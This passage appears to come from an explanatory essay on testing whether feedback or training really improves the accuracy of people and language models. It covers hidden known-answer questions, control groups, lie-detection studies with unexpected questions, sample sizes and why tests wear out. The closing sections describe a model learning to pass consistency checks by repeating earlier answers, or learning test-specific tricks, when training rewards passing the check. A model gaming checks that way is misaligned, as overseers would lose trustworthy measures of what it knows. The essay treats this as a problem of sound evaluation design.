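Nora, Rafael and Clare know they are taking a quiz, and people may answer more carefully in a quiz than at work. Researchers can check for this by mixing questions with known answers into ordinary work. For example, a radiologist's daily work might include old scans of patients whose diagnosis was later confirmed. If the radiologist does as well on these as in an announced test, the improvement is not limited to test conditions.

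This works only if the hidden questions look like the rest. Questions with known answers are often older and clearer than the ones people still argue about, and a model's training text may include the published answers. To check whether the hidden questions stand out, researchers can mix 100 of them with 100 ordinary ones and ask a similar assessor to pick them out. Guessing would usually give between 43% and 57% correct, so a higher score means that the hidden questions are recognisable. A score in that range is reassuring but not conclusive, because an assessor may react to a cue without being able to name it.

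Forecasts largely avoid the problem because nobody knows the outcome when the forecaster answers, and the questions that researchers will score later can look the same as the others.

### Record which answer moved

When an assessor removes a contradiction, researchers can record the old answers, the new one and the correct one. Suppose someone says that city A is larger than city B and, a day later, that B is larger than A. Dropping either answer restores consistency. A person who drops one at random will usually keep the correct answer in 40 to 60 of 100 such cases. Keeping it in 75 would rule out the possibility that the person was only making the answers consistent.

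But a person could make 75 correct repairs without having learned anything, simply by keeping the answer they were surer of. Researchers should therefore also calculate how often the surer answer was the right one. They should also leave out people who changed nothing, whom Antoniades and Ishizaka included.

With probabilities, part of the movement towards the truth comes automatically from removing a contradiction. If someone gives both A and "not A" a 60% chance, changing both to 50% lowers the summed score from 0.52 to 0.50 whatever happens. If the person instead changes them to 80% and 20%, and such answers favour the right side 80% of the time, the expected score is 0.32, and the extra gain of 0.18 reflects what the person knows. If such answers favour the right side only half the time, the expected score is 0.68, which is worse than the original 0.52 even though the answers are now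 coherent.

The record becomes less useful as training succeeds, because an assessor who has learned to avoid contradictions from the start leaves no old answer to compare with the new one.

### Add a control group

Testing whether feedback caused a difference between two tests requires controls. People improve with practice, so some should take both tests without feedback. Others can receive feedback on a sham rule, like the contrary rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, to show how far people change their answers just because they are told to. For a model, a suitable control is the same amount of training on its own unselected answers. Such training was enough to reduce some faults in Africa and Mani's experiments.

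A control can fail if it differs from the treatment in more than one way. People may reject a sham rule because it sounds silly, even if they would obey any sensible-sounding one. A model's unselected answers may be shorter or less varied than the selected ones, which could explain the difference in results.

Researchers can also test the measuring method itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, taken from earlier work by Kaplan, that compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. Kaplan also included changes with a known effect, to check that the method could detect them, and decided in advance how small a difference would count as no difference.

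Deciding this in advance is especially important for showing that reporting has improved, which requires accuracy to stay the same. A small study will often find no significant change in accuracy even when accuracy has changed.

### Ask something the assessor could not prepare for

Psychologists who study lying have looked for questions that liars can't prepare for. The same method might work on any answers that are consistent only because someone practised them, although the liars in these experiments were told to deceive and most people who learn to pass a check don't intend to.

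Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) tested the idea on pairs of people in *Outsmarting the Liars*. A later review by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, with the same main title, describes the design. Some pairs had lunch together in a restaurant, while others only pretended that they had, and all of them had time to prepare. An interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with expected questions, such as what they did in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked unexpected ones, such as where the closest diners sat and who finished eating first, and had each person sketch the layout of the restaurant.

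For the expected questions, the overlap between partners' answers separated liars from truth-tellers no better than chance. For the unexpected ones, it classified up to 80% of pairs correctly. According to a summary of the experiment on the blog of the law firm Bennett & Bennett (2009), the drawings correctly identified 80% of truth-tellers and 75% of liars, while the answers about where things were identified 60% of truth-tellers and 80% of liars.

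These rates are less impressive when liars are rare. If one pair in ten is lying, the drawings will correctly flag 7.5% of all pairs and wrongly flag 18%, so about 70% of the flagged pairs will be honest.

Later results are weaker. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018), 60 students carried out a task around a university campus and another 60 pretended that they had. Ten interviewers judged on the spot whether each student was telling the truth. They were right 48% of the time after expected questions, 50% after unexpected questions about planning, and 65% after unexpected questions about space and time. With only 40 interviews of each kind, even the 65% was not significantly better than chance. Other people who read the transcripts did better when the questions were unexpected. The study was not a direct replication,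 because the students had no partners with whom interviewers could compare their answers.

The technique also failed when people were questioned about their plans. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus on a computer and others planned to install a harmless program. Neither human raters nor software found any difference in how detailed or plausible the two groups' answers were.

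Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, combined studies of a broader family of techniques that make lying harder. Observers were right 60% of the time on average, or 55% after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Those who knew which cues to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. If the same applies to assessors, researchers should decide before the test which differences they expect.

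The evidence mostly suggests that consistency alone is a poor guide to whether people are telling the truth. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Liars were as consistent as truth-tellers from one statement to the next. Members of lying groups agreed with one another 0.39 standard deviations less than members of truthful groups, but this difference was not statistically significant. The largest difference was that truth-tellers' statements fitted other evidence better than liars' did, by 1.38 standard deviations.

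Unexpected questions can also be too obscure. *Come lie with me* found that partners agreed less about less noticeable details, and that agreement fell much more among truth-tellers than among liars. The best questions are therefore about something a knowledgeable assessor would know but have had no reason to practise. For example, researchers could ask Nora, Rafael and Clare for the population of each city, then check the figures against their earlier answers and an atlas.

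### Test again later, and on another subject

A later test shows whether an improvement lasts, and a test on another subject shows how far it extends. Rafael's new confidence levels suit these questions about cities, but they could be wrong for questions about rivers. In Haddara and Rahnev's experiment, the benefit of feedback did not even carry over from letters to colours.

An improvement can last without reflecting new knowledge. Workshops on rating errors could change supervisors' marks for months, generally without making the marks more accurate. Real knowledge may also improve answers in only one subject. An atlas, for example, would not help Nora with art history. Testing another subject is therefore most useful when someone claims to have taught a general skill, such as judging one's own answers.

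A model doesn't forget anything while its settings stay fixed, so repeating the test a month later adds little. It makes more sense to test the model again after further training, or on questions about more recent events.

### How many questions does it take?

Many quizzes are too short to detect a five-point gain in accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

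n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the gain researchers want to detect and V is the variance of the change in score on a single question. The two *z*s depend on the risks of error they accept. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the squared term is about 7.85.

If the old and new assessor answer the same questions once each, V is the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right, minus δ². *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) likewise uses this share to estimate how likely a test is to detect a difference. For a gain of five points, the formula gives:

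| Questions on which exactly one is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 620 |
| 40% | about 1,250 |

The 40% applies if accuracy rises from 70% to 75% and the two sets of answers are otherwise unrelated. Researchers who use different questions before and after training therefore need about 1,250 questions in each test. Miller's example gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point gap, but it uses a variance of 1/9 when its assumptions imply 1/12. Correcting the variance lowers the number to about 730.

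With models, researchers can reduce the noise by averaging scores over many answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, of about 4 percentage points with single answers and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

Related questions add less information than independent ones. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by ignoring the grouping. Reducing it to the calculated figure would take nine times as many questions. Similarly, a statement, its negation and its paraphrases may together provide little more information than a single question.

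Experiments on people also need enough participants to detect a real improvement. Suppose everyone answers 100 questions before and 100 after, and feedback raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. Detecting that gain against a control group takes about 26 people per group if everyone gains equally, and about 42 if the true gains have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Stone and Opel's groups had 25 to 30 people.

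Showing that accuracy has not changed is harder. If training turns 10% of answers from wrong to right and another 10% from right to wrong, it takes about 690 questions to show that accuracy changed by less than five percentage points, and about 4,300 to show that it changed by less than two.

### When nobody can check the answers

Most of these tests need correct answers, which may not exist for a forecast about 2060 or a judgement about which of two harms is worse. If a correct answer exists but nobody knows it yet, contradictions still set a minimum for the number of errors. Before the feedback, Nora contradicted herself on 33% of the questions when the cities swapped places. One answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 16.5% of all her answers were wrong. The actual error rate was 25%, because she sometimes made the same mistake both times. Contradictions can't set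 a maximum, because someone who always repeats their mistakes never contradicts themselves.

Agreement between several assessors can reveal more, but only under a strong assumption. Suppose three assessors answer yes-or-no questions, each does better than guessing, and their errors are unrelated. If two of them are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, they agree on a share *a* of the questions, where

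2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The accuracy of three assessors can be calculated without knowing any correct answers, because the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the first and second assessors agree on 68% of the questions, and each agrees with the third on 62%, solving the equations gives accuracies of 80% for the first two and 70% for the third.

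The method fails when assessors share their mistakes. Suppose the first two learned from the same textbook and agree on 90% of the questions, although each is still right only 80% of the time. The equations would then give each an accuracy of about 95%. Language models trained on much the same text are likely to have this problem, and training them to agree would make it worse.

Researchers can also ask related questions whose answers can be checked. For example, experts who forecast illness rates for 2035 could also forecast the rate for each year before then. Accurate forecasts for the early years would be some evidence that the later ones are accurate, though the evidence would be weaker for years further ahead. In the interview studies, outside evidence separated liars from truth-tellers far better than consistency did, so it is probably worth checking any that exists, even if it covers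 only part of an answer.

Without outcomes, nobody can tell whether a drop in confidence is an improvement. If Rafael and Clare had answered questions about 2060, both would have become more cautious on average, and their answers alone would not show whose caution was justified. Researchers could still see that Clare no longer treats easy and hard questions differently. For judgements such as trade-offs between harms, they can ask what new consideration led to a change and whether the person still accepts it later. This shows whether the person has thought further, but not whether the new judgement is right.

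### Why a test wears out

A held-out check is informative only while the easiest way to do better on it is to know more. The swapped cities distinguish Nora from the others because none of the three has practised that relation. If the next round of feedback covers it, all three can learn to look up their earlier answer and repeat it. Their clash rates would then fall to zero and no longer measure what they know. The same can happen in a model when training rewards passing the check.

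A test can also become misleading when developers use it only to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 versions of a model, none of which is better than the original, and test each on 620 questions. If training changes whether the answer is right on 20% of the questions, and luck affects each version independently, the best version will look about 3.4 points better by luck alone, and there is a 40% chance that at least one version will show a statistically significant gain. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this by counting every comparison, including those that nobody reports. But it corrects only for luck, so it can't show whether a model has learned a trick that works on the test.

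Developers can keep a final set of questions that they use only once, and write new relations for each round of training. Real events keep providing new questions. Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model for forecasting past events and then tested it on later ones. The Brier score was still informative, even though it resembled the reward, because the model could not have memorised the new outcomes. Once those outcomes enter the training data, developers need to use later ones for the next test.
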